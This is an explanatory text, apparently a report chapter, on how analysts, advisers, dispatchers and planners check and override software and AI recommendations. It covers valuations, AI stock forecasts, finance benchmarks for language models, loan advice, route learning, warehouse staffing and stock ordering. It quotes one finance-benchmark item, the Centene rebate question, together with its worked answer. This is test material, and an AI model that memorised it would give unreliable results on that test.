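The corrected value is below the market price, so the reason to buy no longer holds. Removing the gain alone would have given £12.00, which is close to the corrected value only because the rent and the cash nearly cancel out.

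The gain also distorts growth. If the company earned £7.5 million the year before, its profit seems to have risen by 60%, but without the gain it rose by about 7%. A model that extends the trend would carry the error into next year's forecast. It is therefore better to correct the profit figure and rerun the software than to mark down the final valuation by hand.

### Incentives, old assumptions and untraceable figures

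Companies often do this sorting themselves and publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out items they call exceptional. Managers have an interest in which items are left out, especially if their bonuses depend on the adjusted figure. If a company reports £3 million of exceptional restructuring costs in four years out of five, those costs average £2.4 million a year, and an analyst should probably treat them as an ordinary cost of the business. Software that uses the adjusted profit will leave these costs out every time.

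The analyst also has to ask which years the forecast is based on and what has changed since. The company may have bought a rival or lost its largest customer, or interest rates may have risen. Interest rates matter a great deal in a discounted cash flow valuation, which adds up future cash after reducing each year's amount for the wait and the risk. For a company whose cash flow grows steadily forever, the sum simplifies to

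value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A company with a cash flow of £10 million, growth of 2% and a discount rate of 8% is worth £167 million. At a discount rate of 9%, it is worth £143 million. *FrontierFinance* (April 2026), a test of financial modelling, notes that an error of one percentage point can shift the valuation of a large company by hundreds of millions of dollars. A spreadsheet with an outdated discount rate can give a valuation that is far too high even if the arithmetic is correct.

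The analyst should trace every important figure to a document and check how the document defines it. For example, American health insurers must pay rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. One question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), a test of language models, was whether the insurer Centene had to pay rebates in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer to owing them.

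The model divided Centene's 2020 medical costs of $86.3 billion by premium revenue of $100.1 billion and got 86.2%, just above the higher threshold. Dividing by premium and service revenue together would have given 83.1%, below that threshold. The answer quoted the company's definition, so a reader could confirm that the first calculation was right. It also cited a note in the accounts showing that Centene owed $238 million in rebates on particular plans at the end of 2020, although the company as a whole was above the threshold. An analyst who copied only the "no" would have missed the rebates.

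### An AI stock analyst

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst to find out how much human analysts can add to a forecast when they and the software have the same public information. The AI forecast share prices 12 months ahead, and the researchers compared its forecasts with those that professional analysts had made for the same companies on the same dates between 2001 and 2018. They chose prices over earnings because managers have some control over reported earnings and a reason to meet analysts' published forecasts.

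In the January 2022 draft by Cao and colleagues, the AI used past prices and earnings, company accounts, industry and economic data, and the tone of company filings, but none of the analysts' forecasts. For each year, the researchers trained it on the previous three years. If the market had fallen in one of those years, they extended the training period to include the three years before the fall, so that the data covered good times as well as bad.

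The researchers then made a second version by adding the analysts' recent forecasts and track records to the AI's inputs. The table shows how often each forecast came closer to the actual price. The published figures in the third row come from a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect. The others come from a university summary, Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024).

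| Result | 2022 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| AI beat the analyst | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| Analyst, after a correction for predictable bias, beat the AI | 48.2% | 46.5% |
| AI with analysts' forecasts beat the AI alone | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Analysts' extreme errors that the combination avoided | 76.3% | about 90% |
| The AI's extreme errors that the combination avoided | 32.2% | about 40% |

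The AI's lead was modest, since an individual analyst still came closer in about 45% of cases. In the draft, the small group of analysts who had been better than average in each of the previous five years did as well as the AI, beating it 49.9% of the time. The lead also depended on the quality of the AI. The first model the researchers tried, a simple statistical one, lost to the analysts in about three-quarters of cases.

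The analysts' errors came partly from optimism, as their median forecast was 8% too high. Analysts may want to please companies that are their firm's clients, or to keep their access to managers. In the draft, correcting such biases closed 69% of the gap between the analysts and the AI, but the same calculation with the published figures gives only about 22%. So it is uncertain how much of the AI's lead came from the analysts' biases and how much from the AI's use of information.

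In the combined version, a model used the analysts' forecasts along with all the other inputs. No analyst saw the AI's forecast and then decided whether to change it. The result is good evidence that analysts had information the AI lacked, but the study did not test whether they would have improved the AI's forecasts by overriding them.

The figures for extreme errors are less impressive than they sound, because the AI alone avoided about the same share of the analysts' extreme errors as the combination did. Cao and colleagues called an error extreme if it was larger than 90% of analysts' errors for the same company over the previous three years. According to the draft, in 1,000 forecasts the analysts made 108 such errors and the AI made 124, and in 25 cases both did. The AI alone therefore avoided 83 of the analysts' 108 errors, or 77%.

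A fairer measure is the total number of extreme errors the combination made, counting both those it failed to correct and the new ones it introduced. That total is about 99 per 1,000, a fifth fewer than the AI alone and 8% fewer than the analysts. The published percentages are higher, so the final version of the model may have done better.

### Companies where analysts helped most

Analysts' forecasts added most to the AI's for companies with illiquid (rarely traded) shares. They also helped more when a company had volatile earnings, a lot of debt, which raises the risk of financial distress, or many intangible assets, such as research, software and staff skills. Investors can learn relatively little from these companies' accounts. For instance, companies generally have to record research spending as a cost in the year it occurs, so a promising drug and a failed one can look alike in the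 accounts until one reaches the market.

The AI alone did better against analysts when a company published many announcements, presumably because it could process them all. But when the AI's forecasts were combined with the analysts', the analysts contributed no less for these companies. Analysts at large brokers beat the AI more often than those at small brokers, yet both groups added about as much to the combined forecasts. An analyst at a small broker may therefore be worth consulting even if their forecasts are less accurate than the AI's.

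Cao and colleagues also studied what happened when analysts gained access to new data that needed machine processing, such as satellite images of shops' car parks. Analysts who covered the affected companies improved relative to the AI, but the improvement was clear only at brokers that were hiring many people with AI skills. The researchers could not see which analysts had used the images, so the evidence that using AI improved their forecasts is indirect.

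The study covers forecasts up to 2018, and its AI reduced company filings to measures of positive or negative tone. A current language model can read the note about the depot sale and may recognise the gain as a one-off. The analyst's advantage in reading accounts has probably narrowed since then, though the tests so far suggest it has not disappeared.

### Tests of language models in 2026

Vals AI tests language models on the kind of questions a bank might give a second- or third-year analyst. The models can search company filings and use a calculator. In version 2 of the test, an answer scores zero if it gets any essential fact or number wrong, and otherwise earns partial credit. The table lists the best score for each type of task at the end of October 2026. Google makes the Gemini models, and Meta makes the Muse Spark models.

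| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing earnings | 84.8% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Summarising and comparing filings | 83.4% | Muse Spark 1.3 Max |
| Extracting and calculating reported figures | 81.8% | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Analysing share-price moves | 79.7% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Analysing disclosures | 74.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Making adjustments | 60.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Comparing valuations of similar companies | 52.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
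| Working out prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Building a financial model | 34.5% | Muse Spark 1.2 |

The best models can now find a figure in a filing and summarise the filing well most of the time, though both tasks used to be seriously difficult. Vals AI dropped its simple retrieval questions from version 2. The *FrontierFinance* (2026) test published in August, which is unrelated to the April test of the same name, also starts from the observation that recent models have largely mastered narrow, well-defined tasks. The remaining errors are concentrated in work that requires reconciling several documents or choosing assumptions. The depot example falls in the middle of the table because the software must detect that an adjustment is needed before making it.

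A model's general reputation or price is a poor guide to how well it will do this work. Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score, 65.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6%. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came 34th with 53.5%. Astra cost $6.82 per question, while GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.9% at about $0.10 per question.

Comparisons over time need care because the questions change. The June edition of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), which used an easier version of the test, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first with 64.4%. The same model scored 51.5% on version 2. The top score barely changed between June and October, although the October test had harder questions and stricter marking.

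Some of the lowest scores also reflect how exact an answer has to be. When OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Nano built a discounted cash flow valuation, its figures were close to the expected ones but still failed most of the checks. A professional might fail too. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Song and Bai (2026) graded financial models that different analysts had built for the same company against each other, and the median score was only 0.33. Vals AI tries to avoid this problem by asking only questions with one clear answer, but much of valuation has no such answer.

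Song and Bai graded the mechanical parts of a financial model, which can be right or wrong, separately from the assumptions, which they compared with the range professionals use, based on 1,001 valuations of 922 companies. Even on this fairer test, language-model agents were far better at constructing a financial model than at deriving the company-specific assumptions, and further training did not close the gap. A reviewer should probably confirm that the inputs are right, then spend most of her time on the growth rate, profit margins and discount rate.

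Two other tests provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) uses 100 questions based on those of working analysts, only half of them about listed shares. GPT-6 Astra scored well below full marks, but another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the marking schemes under expert guidance, so an answer may lose marks for departing from a mistaken scheme. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports a test of complete research reports in which professional analysts scored 2.84 out of 4 and AI systems 2.31.

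### When a banker has the final say

Many investors get advice from their bank, which may come from software, a banker or both. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a banker's involvement improves the advice and whether it makes customers more likely to follow it. They ran the experiment in 2021 at two branches of a large German savings bank. The investments were personal loans from an online lending platform, and the researchers already knew which borrowers had defaulted.

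To measure the quality of the advice, the researchers asked 27 bankers to assess ten loans each from a set of 24. The AI was trained on about 1.06 million earlier loans and predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan that the AI used, including the borrower's income and occupation. They made a first assessment, saw the AI's risk rating and then gave their final advice. The researchers paid them for correct recommendations.

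The bankers' final advice differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and was 3 percentage points less accurate overall, which implies that the bankers were right in roughly 45% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. The difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment showed no clear harm from giving bankers the final say, and no benefit either. But it included only 27 bankers, and a rough calculation from the reported statistics puts the effect on accuracy between a loss of about 8 points and a gain of about 2.

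A benefit would have been surprising because the bankers could not speak to the borrowers or ask for documents, so they lacked the soft information that helped the Chinese loan officers.

The effect on customers was much clearer. For each of ten loans, 130 customers received €100 to invest or keep. They decided once without advice and again after receiving it. The researchers randomly assigned them to be told that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The last two groups received the same advice, but the researchers didn't mention the AI to the banker group.

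On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice and among customers. The gap was 21 points for risky loans and too uncertain to distinguish from zero for safer ones.

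Customers were no more likely to follow the banker and AI together than a banker who appeared to work alone. The banker's presence seems to have persuaded them more than the belief that two advisers are better than one. In a later online experiment, Yang and colleagues gave 100 participants the same advice and told them it was right about 70% of the time. The results suggested that people felt more comfortable relying on advice when a banker was involved, even though they had no reason to think it was more accurate.

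Customers in the field experiment gained from following the advice because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved. The calculation uses a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to cases where a customer lost nearly everything, so it doesn't mean the average customer had 45% more euros. The researchers also warn that the same trust would hurt customers if the advice were poor. A banker who passes on the software's advice unchanged makes customers more likely to act on it, so she has good reason to check it first.

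### What the client can bear

The AI in this experiment recommended a loan whenever the loan's expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money. The AI and the bankers both advised a "typical customer", and the bank required identical advice for everyone in the same group. This was harmless when customers were investing money from the researchers. When customers invest their own savings, the adviser also has to consider suitability, meaning whether an investment fits the customer's aims, knowledge and ability to absorb a loss.

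Suppose a client has £40,000, and a questionnaire classes her as willing to take moderate risk. The software proposes putting 60% into shares and the rest into safer investments. In conversation, the adviser learns that she will need £35,000 next year as a deposit on a flat. If shares fall by 30%, her £24,000 in shares becomes £16,800. Even if the rest holds its value, she has £32,800 and cannot pay the deposit. The forecast for shares may be sound and her attitude to risk unchanged, but she can afford to lose only £5,000.

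The amount and date of the deposit are hard information, so the adviser can enter them and ask for a new proposal. Other facts are harder to record. A client may say he is comfortable with losses although he sold everything the last time the market fell, and the adviser has to decide which to believe. A client's other finances matter too. A driver at the haulage company who already owns its shares should probably not buy more, even if they are worth £18, because he could lose his job and his savings at the same time if the company has a bad year.

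## Correcting a route, load or work schedule

The financial adviser could fix her client's portfolio by entering the amount and date of the deposit and asking for a new proposal. The dispatcher at the delivery depot often can't do this, because the software has no field for some of what he knows. Suppose the cheapest plan for tomorrow sends a new driver who has no site card to a building site that requires one. It also loads another van with a washing machine for the first customer and a pallet of tiles for the last. Both fit by weight and volume, but the pallet has to stand next to the doors, where it will block the washing machine.

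A plan can be optimal on paper when nobody has entered a constraint about site cards or the position of pallets. Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* that far fewer plans work in practice than the software allows. Planners therefore edit many plans by hand before use.

### Standing rules and chance disruptions

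The site card is an implicit constraint that applies every week, so the lasting remedy is to add it to the software. A burst water main that closes a road for a day is a disruption, and the dispatcher needs a different plan only for that day. He can block the road in the software and recalculate the routes or, if the vans have already left, redirect the two or three that would have used the road.

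Mixing these up causes problems. If the dispatcher treats the site card as a one-off problem, he has to make the same correction every morning, and the depot is in trouble when he goes on holiday. If someone enters the closed road as a permanent rule, vans will still take the detour after the road reopens. Asking whether he would make the same change next Tuesday can help the dispatcher tell the two apart. Some rules fall in between, such as weight limits on forest roads during the spring thaw, and these need a start date and an end date.

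Old plans rarely show whether a planner made a change to follow a standing rule or to react to events. Abdellaoui and colleagues worked with a Canadian forestry company whose planners adjusted routes continuously and did not always record their changes. The final plans mixed standing rules with reactions to closed roads, broken equipment and shifts in demand, so the researchers couldn't learn the rules directly from them. An employer gets much more useful data when dispatchers pick a reason from a short list each time they move a stop.

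### Learning from log-truck planners

The forestry company runs about 110 trucks, which leave their home bases, collect logs at more than 900 forest sites and take them to 50 mills. The optimiser's plans have to fit opening hours, each mill's demand and the number of loading machines available. The plans left out many informal conventions, and planners spent an average of one to two hours a day changing the routes to fit them.

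The researchers' method learns from the gap between the plan the optimiser proposed and the plan the company carried out. From many such pairs, a predictor estimates how likely each possible trip by each truck is to appear in the final plan. The optimiser then runs again, this time with a charge for every departure from these predictions:

total to minimise = cost of the trips + penalty × departures from learned practice

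In this invented example, the size of the penalty determines which plan ranks better. Plan A costs 1,000 and breaks one learned rule, while plan B costs 1,012 and breaks none.

| Penalty per broken rule | Total for plan A | Total for plan B | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,012 | A |
| 10 | 1,010 | 1,012 | A |
| 200 | 1,200 | 1,012 | B |

The choice changes at a penalty of 12, the extra cost of obeying the rule. With a penalty of 200, the software would obey the rule even if plan B cost 1,199.

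The actual method measures departures by degree. The predictor gives each trip a number between 0 and 1. The software's own choice counts as 1 if it uses the trip and 0 if it doesn't, and the software multiplies the penalty by the difference between the two numbers. Suppose the penalty is 200 and the prediction for a trip is 0.05, meaning planners hardly ever make it. Using the trip adds a penalty of 190 and leaving it out adds 10, so the software will use it only if doing so saves more than 180. If the prediction is 0.4, the saving only has to exceed 40. A prediction of 0.5 has no influence on the choice.

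Conventions that the company could break for a good enough reason work well as penalties in the software, but a legal limit on driving hours belongs there as a fixed constraint, because no fuel saving would justify breaking it.

### Five rules and 20 test weeks

Since the real edits were unusable, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked the planners which kinds of rule they applied most often. They then used software to find, for each week, the cheapest plan that was similar to the optimal one and obeyed a given rule. The planners reviewed these plans and confirmed that they were realistic. The "executed" plans in this study are therefore simulations based on what planners said they do.

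The researchers tried three predictors: a linear formula, a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) and a neural network that also takes neighbouring trips into account. A combined version uses the most confident predictor for each trip, meaning the one whose estimate is furthest from 0.5. The table shows how much more the plans cost than plans made by an optimiser that had the exact rules from the start.

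| Rule | Best single predictor | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Certain trucks may not visit a particular forest site | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Trucks from one home base may not go to certain sites | 0.54% | 0.15% |
| Certain trucks may not visit two groups of sites on the same day | 3.39% | 1.33% |
| Certain mills accept no deliveries after a set time | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Only one of two groups of mills can receive deliveries in the morning | 0.04% | 0.04% |
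| All five rules together | 1.82% | 1.64% |

The plans satisfied every rule in every test week, but Abdellaoui and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the penalty. Once the penalty is large enough, the software will follow the rules with any predictor that does better than chance. They found that a penalty of about 200 was enough for all five rules. The extra cost is a better test than compliance because it rises when the software avoids trips that the rules would have allowed.

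The 1.64% leaves out the cost of following the rules. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 1,000 without the rules and 1,030 with all five written in. The learned plan would then cost about 1,047, with 30 of the increase due to the rules and 17 due to having to guess them. When planners can state a rule, the company should therefore write it into the software if possible. The planners in this study had named all five. The method would be most useful for rules that nobody can put into words, or that change faster than the company can find a specialist to enter them, but the study did not test it on such rules.

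Abdellaoui and colleagues also write that the method reduces the daily work of adjusting plans, but nobody has measured this. Planners previously spent one to two hours a day on adjustments. The researchers expect to see the saving in a pilot, which was still in preparation when the paper appeared. Planners reviewed the new plans and judged them fit to carry out. All 20 test weeks fell between October 2024 and mid-January 2025, so the results cover only autumn and winter. The combined method took about 17 minutes to produce a plan, compared with 10 for the original software, but the extra time would hardly matter to a planner who saves an hour of editing.

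### Packers who choose a different box

Software can also predict when workers will depart from its instructions and change those instructions in advance. At the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, packers follow an algorithm's instructions on which box to use and in what order to pack the items. The algorithm is designed to fill each box as fully as possible. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing.

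The researchers distinguish two kinds of deviation by their cause. In information deviations, the worker knows something the algorithm does not and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might notice that a padded jacket squashes down to half its listed size. In complexity deviations, the worker can't carry out the instruction exactly, or doesn't want to. Seven items may fit a box in only one arrangement, and a packer who can't find it after two attempts will use a bigger box.

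Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and a new algorithm changed the instructions for those packages. A large experiment randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the model had picked out, the new algorithm reduced the share moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%.

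This is stronger evidence than the log-truck study provides, because real workers packed real orders and the algorithm was randomly assigned. The gain applies only to the targeted packages, though, and workers still changed the box for nearly a quarter of them. The new algorithm can also save time whether or not the packer was right to prefer the larger box, because a packer who would have switched to it anyway can start with it. A company that wants to use less cardboard would still have to find out whether the smaller box was practical.

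WashU Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) quotes the team as wanting AI to support people's work "while always empowering human judgment, oversight and discretion". Their experiment fits that aim, since packers could still choose another box.

### Drivers who change the order of stops

Delivery drivers also depart from prescribed routes, and they do so regularly enough for software to predict. In a 2021 competition held by Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, teams studied thousands of routes that Amazon drivers had driven, then predicted the order in which drivers would visit the stops on other routes. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, by the winning team of William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, explains that a driver's order may depend on how the warehouse sorts the parcels, how staff load the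 van and what the driver prefers, as well as on distance.

Their program used an ordinary route optimiser and added penalties for breaking patterns found in past routes, such as finishing one zone before starting the next. The competition scored routes on how closely they resembled the drivers' routes, not on how much time or fuel they saved, so its results can't show whether drivers improve on the shortest route. A driver who finishes a zone first may save ten minutes of searching the van for parcels, or he may just like working that way. To find out, a depot would have to time comparable routes, some driven zone by zone and others in the shortest order, including parking and walking to the door.

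### Managers who edit staffing plans

A warehouse manager who edits a staffing plan may have information about the next hour's work that the software lacks, but she also has her own targets. Amazon has struggled with this for years. In spring 2019, according to BloombergQuint, executives told managers at one of its flagship warehouses to rely on AutoFlow, a program that recommended how many people each area needed and updated every 15 minutes. Early versions had suggested putting half an employee at one station and half at another. Managers could override an obvious mistake, but their bosses mostly wanted them to leave the program alone so that developers could learn from its failures. The head of the shipping department called this "a really hard pill to swallow". He believed his team would do better without AutoFlow.

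In July 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents and messages about a newer set of staffing tools. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, managers ignored recommendations, asked engineers to switch off automatic functions and found ways around the system. Some kept more staff than they needed and hid the extra hours by editing time records. The documents put the tools' potential savings at hundreds of millions of dollars a year across dozens of sites, and listed enforcing the recommendations as the goal for 2026.

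According to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, some of the managers complained that the software recommended removing people after a brief dip in parcels, although volume could recover within minutes. Others complained that it took workers away from critical areas or left them with nothing to do while different systems synchronised. One manager asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavily built man was much better at chasing parcels than a 67-year-old woman weighing less than 45 kilos.

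Some of these are complaints about missing information, and a firm can check them. If volume does recover within ten minutes, the software should wait ten minutes before moving anyone. But BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* also describes managers who worried that too few staff would hurt their own area's productivity. A manager whose bosses judge her on her own area has reason to keep people that another area needs more. This is an agency problem like the one among the Chinese loan officers, and better forecasts won't solve it.

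Amazon disputes the story. It told Business Insider that it was testing the technology at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final decisions, that the quoted document came from an early planning stage, and that the savings were theoretical. These accounts show why managers edit schedules, but none gives the share of recommendations that managers changed or compares the results of those changes with what the software had proposed.

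According to one of the documents, Amazon could not properly measure the algorithm's accuracy without making managers follow it. This argument has some merit, because when a manager keeps 12 people in an area and the software recommended nine, nobody finds out how nine would have coped. But imposing the recommendation everywhere would leave Amazon with no results from managers' own decisions to compare. Amazon could instead follow the software on randomly chosen shifts, let managers decide on the others, and compare parcels handled, delays and overtime across the whole building.

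### The risk of copying bad habits

Software that learns from people's edits may also learn their mistakes. Suppose the dispatcher never sends one driver to the northern suburbs because the two of them argued about it in 2019. A predictor can't distinguish this habit from a rule about site cards. The Amazon manager's remark about the 67-year-old is a more serious case. It may reflect real knowledge of what one employee can do, but software trained on many such assignments could learn never to give older workers a particular job.

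Manual fixes can also make the whole plan worse. Suppose the dispatcher moves the building site stop from van 3 to van 5 because van 5's driver has a site card, and this adds 12 kilometres. Van 5 will now reach a pharmacy late, so he moves the pharmacy to van 2, which adds another nine. If he had entered the site card requirement as a rule and run the software again, it might have swapped two neighbouring groups of stops and added only six kilometres instead of 21. Abdellaoui and colleagues warn that planners usually make such changes under time pressure, without seeing their effect on the whole plan, and that the quality of the changes varies from planner to planner.

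Software trained on the dispatcher's final plan would learn the pharmacy's move to van 2 as well as the site-card rule. The log-truck study avoided this problem because its simulated plans were the cheapest nearby plans that obeyed each rule. Real edits can include clumsy repairs and changes made out of a grudge, so learning from them will probably be harder.

The researchers' safeguard is to show the planner two plans, one from the original software and one that follows learned practice, and let the planner choose. The planner can then see how much past practice costs. If avoiding the northern suburbs costs £35 a day, someone will probably ask why the depot does it. The comparison works best one habit at a time, because a total for 20 habits doesn't show which are wasteful.

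The penalty also offers some protection, since a large enough saving can outweigh a habit. But a penalty high enough to make the software always follow good rules will also preserve most bad ones. In the small case above, with a penalty of 200, the software would spend up to 199 to avoid breaking a rule that might have no purpose.

Regular retraining could make a dispatcher's habit harder to remove. Abdellaoui and colleagues propose retraining the predictors each week on recent plans. Once the software has learned to keep a driver out of the north, its plans will do so. If the dispatcher accepts them, the next week's training data will contain more evidence for the habit, even if he hasn't thought about it again. A depot can guard against this by keeping a list of learned rules in plain words, with a reason and a review date for each, and occasionally running the software without them.

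For larger decisions, such as which warehouse should stock a product, a company can simulate options it has never tried. *SPORD* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning platform at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, whose past data cover only the choices people made. If staff have always kept a product in one regional warehouse, the data don't show how another would have performed, so a program that imitates past decisions can't judge the alternative. The platform therefore simulates the cost and service of each workable option, and an optimiser selects the best combination.

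The researchers, some of whom work for JD.com, report that the share of orders served from another region fell from 6.1% to 4.9%. This is the company's own figure, and other changes during the period may have contributed. A simulation also depends on the rules experts put into it. If those rules don't specify where pallets must stand, the simulation will accept the van with the washing machine behind the tiles.

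### Asking questions about a plan

He and colleagues also found that business leaders seldom accept a plan they can't examine. They want to see quickly what happens if they swap one warehouse for another. To find out, planners usually need a specialist to change the mathematical model and run it again. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that let planners at Microsoft ask such questions in ordinary language.

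The company uses an optimiser to decide which supplier should provide a group of servers, when they should reach a data centre and where to install them. A planner might ask how much more it would cost to have the servers arrive a week earlier. A language model turns the question into a small change to the optimiser's code, in this case a new constraint on the arrival date. The optimiser solves the changed problem, and the language model reports the difference in cost. The language model doesn't need to work out the plan itself or have access to the company's data.

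The same approach can help with disruptions. If a winter storm shuts a factory for seven days, a planner can ask for a plan that doesn't use that factory and see the new cost and how much demand would go unmet. At the depot, the dispatcher could ask what it would cost to reserve the building site for drivers with a site card before deciding whether to make that a permanent rule.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that the system was about 90% accurate with OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimate that it saved planners about 23% of the time they spent investigating these plans. Some answers that used to take days now take minutes. The overall saving is smaller than this suggests, perhaps because much of the old delay was waiting rather than work, and because the tool handles only the most common questions. A separate tool, which explains monthly changes in demand for servers, cut a task from about a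 week to minutes. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and they describe no comparison group, so these figures are best read as a company's account of its own system. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

If the system answers 90% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, a planner who asks ten questions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Some of these errors are hard to notice because the optimiser may give a correct answer to the wrong question. If the planner asks whether the company could use a factory "better", the language model has to guess whether that means lower costs, higher output or a steadier workload. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest training planners to ask more precise questions or having the system ask what they mean. They also found that the technology could not yet reliably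 build a model of a complex industrial operation from scratch.

A planner can catch many of these mistakes if the system states in plain words which constraint it added or removed before it gives the new cost. If the dispatcher asks about drivers with site cards and the screen shows "van 5 must visit the building site", he can see that the software has assigned a specific van without requiring a driver with a site card.

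## Adjusting a demand forecast or a stock order

Unlike a dispatcher, a stock planner has to act before customers place their orders, sometimes without knowing whether the last shipment will arrive. Software typically gives her a demand forecast, a recommended order or both, and she can change either. Her overrides are easier to evaluate than a loan officer's because the firm learns within weeks how much it sold.

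### Ordering up to a target

Suppose a wholesaler orders bottled water every Monday and the supplier delivers a week later. The software uses a base-stock rule, which orders enough to bring the stock on hand plus the stock on order up to a target:

order = target − stock on hand − stock on order

If the target is 120 cases, with 20 on hand and 60 on order, the rule gives an order of 40. The planner then phones the haulier and learns that the 60 cases have been lost, so the right order is now 100.

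She could type 100 over the 40, but the software would still count the lost cases as on their way. Suppose the last 20 cases sell during the week. Next Monday the software would count 160 cases on order and recommend buying nothing, although only 100 are coming and it should recommend 20. Deleting the lost shipment from the records corrects both this week's order and later orders.

The target itself depends on a forecast. An order placed today arrives in a week and has to last until the following delivery, so the target covers two weeks of demand plus a margin for unusually high sales:

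target = average weekly demand × weeks covered + safety factor × √(weeks covered) × standard deviation of weekly demand

The standard deviation measures how widely sales vary from week to week. The formula uses a square root because good and bad weeks partly cancel out. The safety factor depends on what a shortage costs compared with a surplus. If the wholesaler loses £2 of profit on each missed sale and pays 50p to store an unsold case for a week, it should aim to have enough stock 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 80%, of the time. When demand follows a bell curve, that gives a safety factor of 0.84. With average weekly sales of 50 cases and a standard deviation of 17, the target is 2 × 50 + 0.84 × √2 × 17, or about 120 cases.

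Baek and colleagues used this rule in their tests of stock ordering, but capped each order at about one week's demand plus a margin to stop the rule from overreacting. In the example, the cap would be 78 cases, so even with the lost shipment deleted, the software would order 78 instead of 100. A planner who doesn't know about the cap may mistake the capped order for a judgement about demand.

### What planners look for

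The rule gives every past week equal weight in its average and counts every shipment that hasn't arrived as stock, so a planner can look for the few kinds of error these can cause.

| What has happened | What the rule gets wrong | What the planner can change |
|---|---|---|
| A shipment is lost | It counts goods that will never arrive | Delete the shipment after checking with the carrier |
| A promotion is coming | It forecasts an ordinary week | Add the expected extra sales for those weeks only |
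| A product is new | It has little or no sales history | Use early orders, supplier news or a similar product's first weeks |
| A season is starting or ending | It averages summer and winter | Use sales from the same weeks of earlier years |
| Demand has changed for good | Old sales hold the average back | Drop the old weeks or give them less weight |

The last row is the hardest to judge. If sales of water rise from 50 cases a week to 80 and stay there, the average of ten old weeks and two new ones is only 55, and the rule will order too little for months. But two high weeks can also be chance, and a planner who drops the old data each time will adjust orders to random changes in sales.

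Language models are also prone to mistaking random variation for a change in demand. In one test by Baek and colleagues, demand varied randomly around 100 units a week. After a week of 145 sales, the model treated this as a shift in demand and forecast 145 to 150 for the next week. Sales over the following five weeks were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. The model kept revising its explanation, first to a smaller rise and then to a cooling after a spike, although average demand had not changed.

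The model was much better than the rule at noticing lost shipments. For a strap top sold by the clothing chain H&M, the rule counted 936 units in the pipeline and recommended ordering nothing. The model noticed that three shipments were long overdue, wrote them off, reduced the count to 390 and ordered 210. In the group of tests where each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving, the rule scored 0.154 on average, while a model that saw the rule's recommendation and could override it scored 0.385. (A score of 1 would mean satisfying all demand without ever storing a leftover unit, which nobody can do in practice.)

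The model responded less to costs than the rule did. When a missed sale cost as much as a week's storage, the model had stock left over in 74% of weeks. When a missed sale cost 19 times as much, it should have kept far more stock, but the share of weeks with leftover stock rose only to 76%. The rule's share rose from 47% to 60%. A planner reviewing a language model's order should therefore check that the order's size suits the product's profit margin, even if the reasoning about demand is good.

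### A formula, a language model and a class of students

In their classroom experiment, Baek and colleagues also had people place orders with only the formula's recommendation to guide them. The participants managed stock of three H&M products, using real sales figures from 2019. Swimwear orders arrived at once. Blazer and trouser orders took a week, but a quarter of the trouser orders never arrived.

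| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's order | 0.466 |
| A language model that saw the formula's order | 0.482 |
| A person who saw the formula's order and the model's order and reasoning | 0.534 |
| A language model with a person's guidance every four weeks | 0.464 |

People improved on the formula, and those who also saw the model's advice did better than the model alone. They tended to change orders just after demand jumped. In summer they ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. In the later weeks they often ordered more trousers than it recommended, because the model sometimes failed to detect lost shipments and followed the formula.

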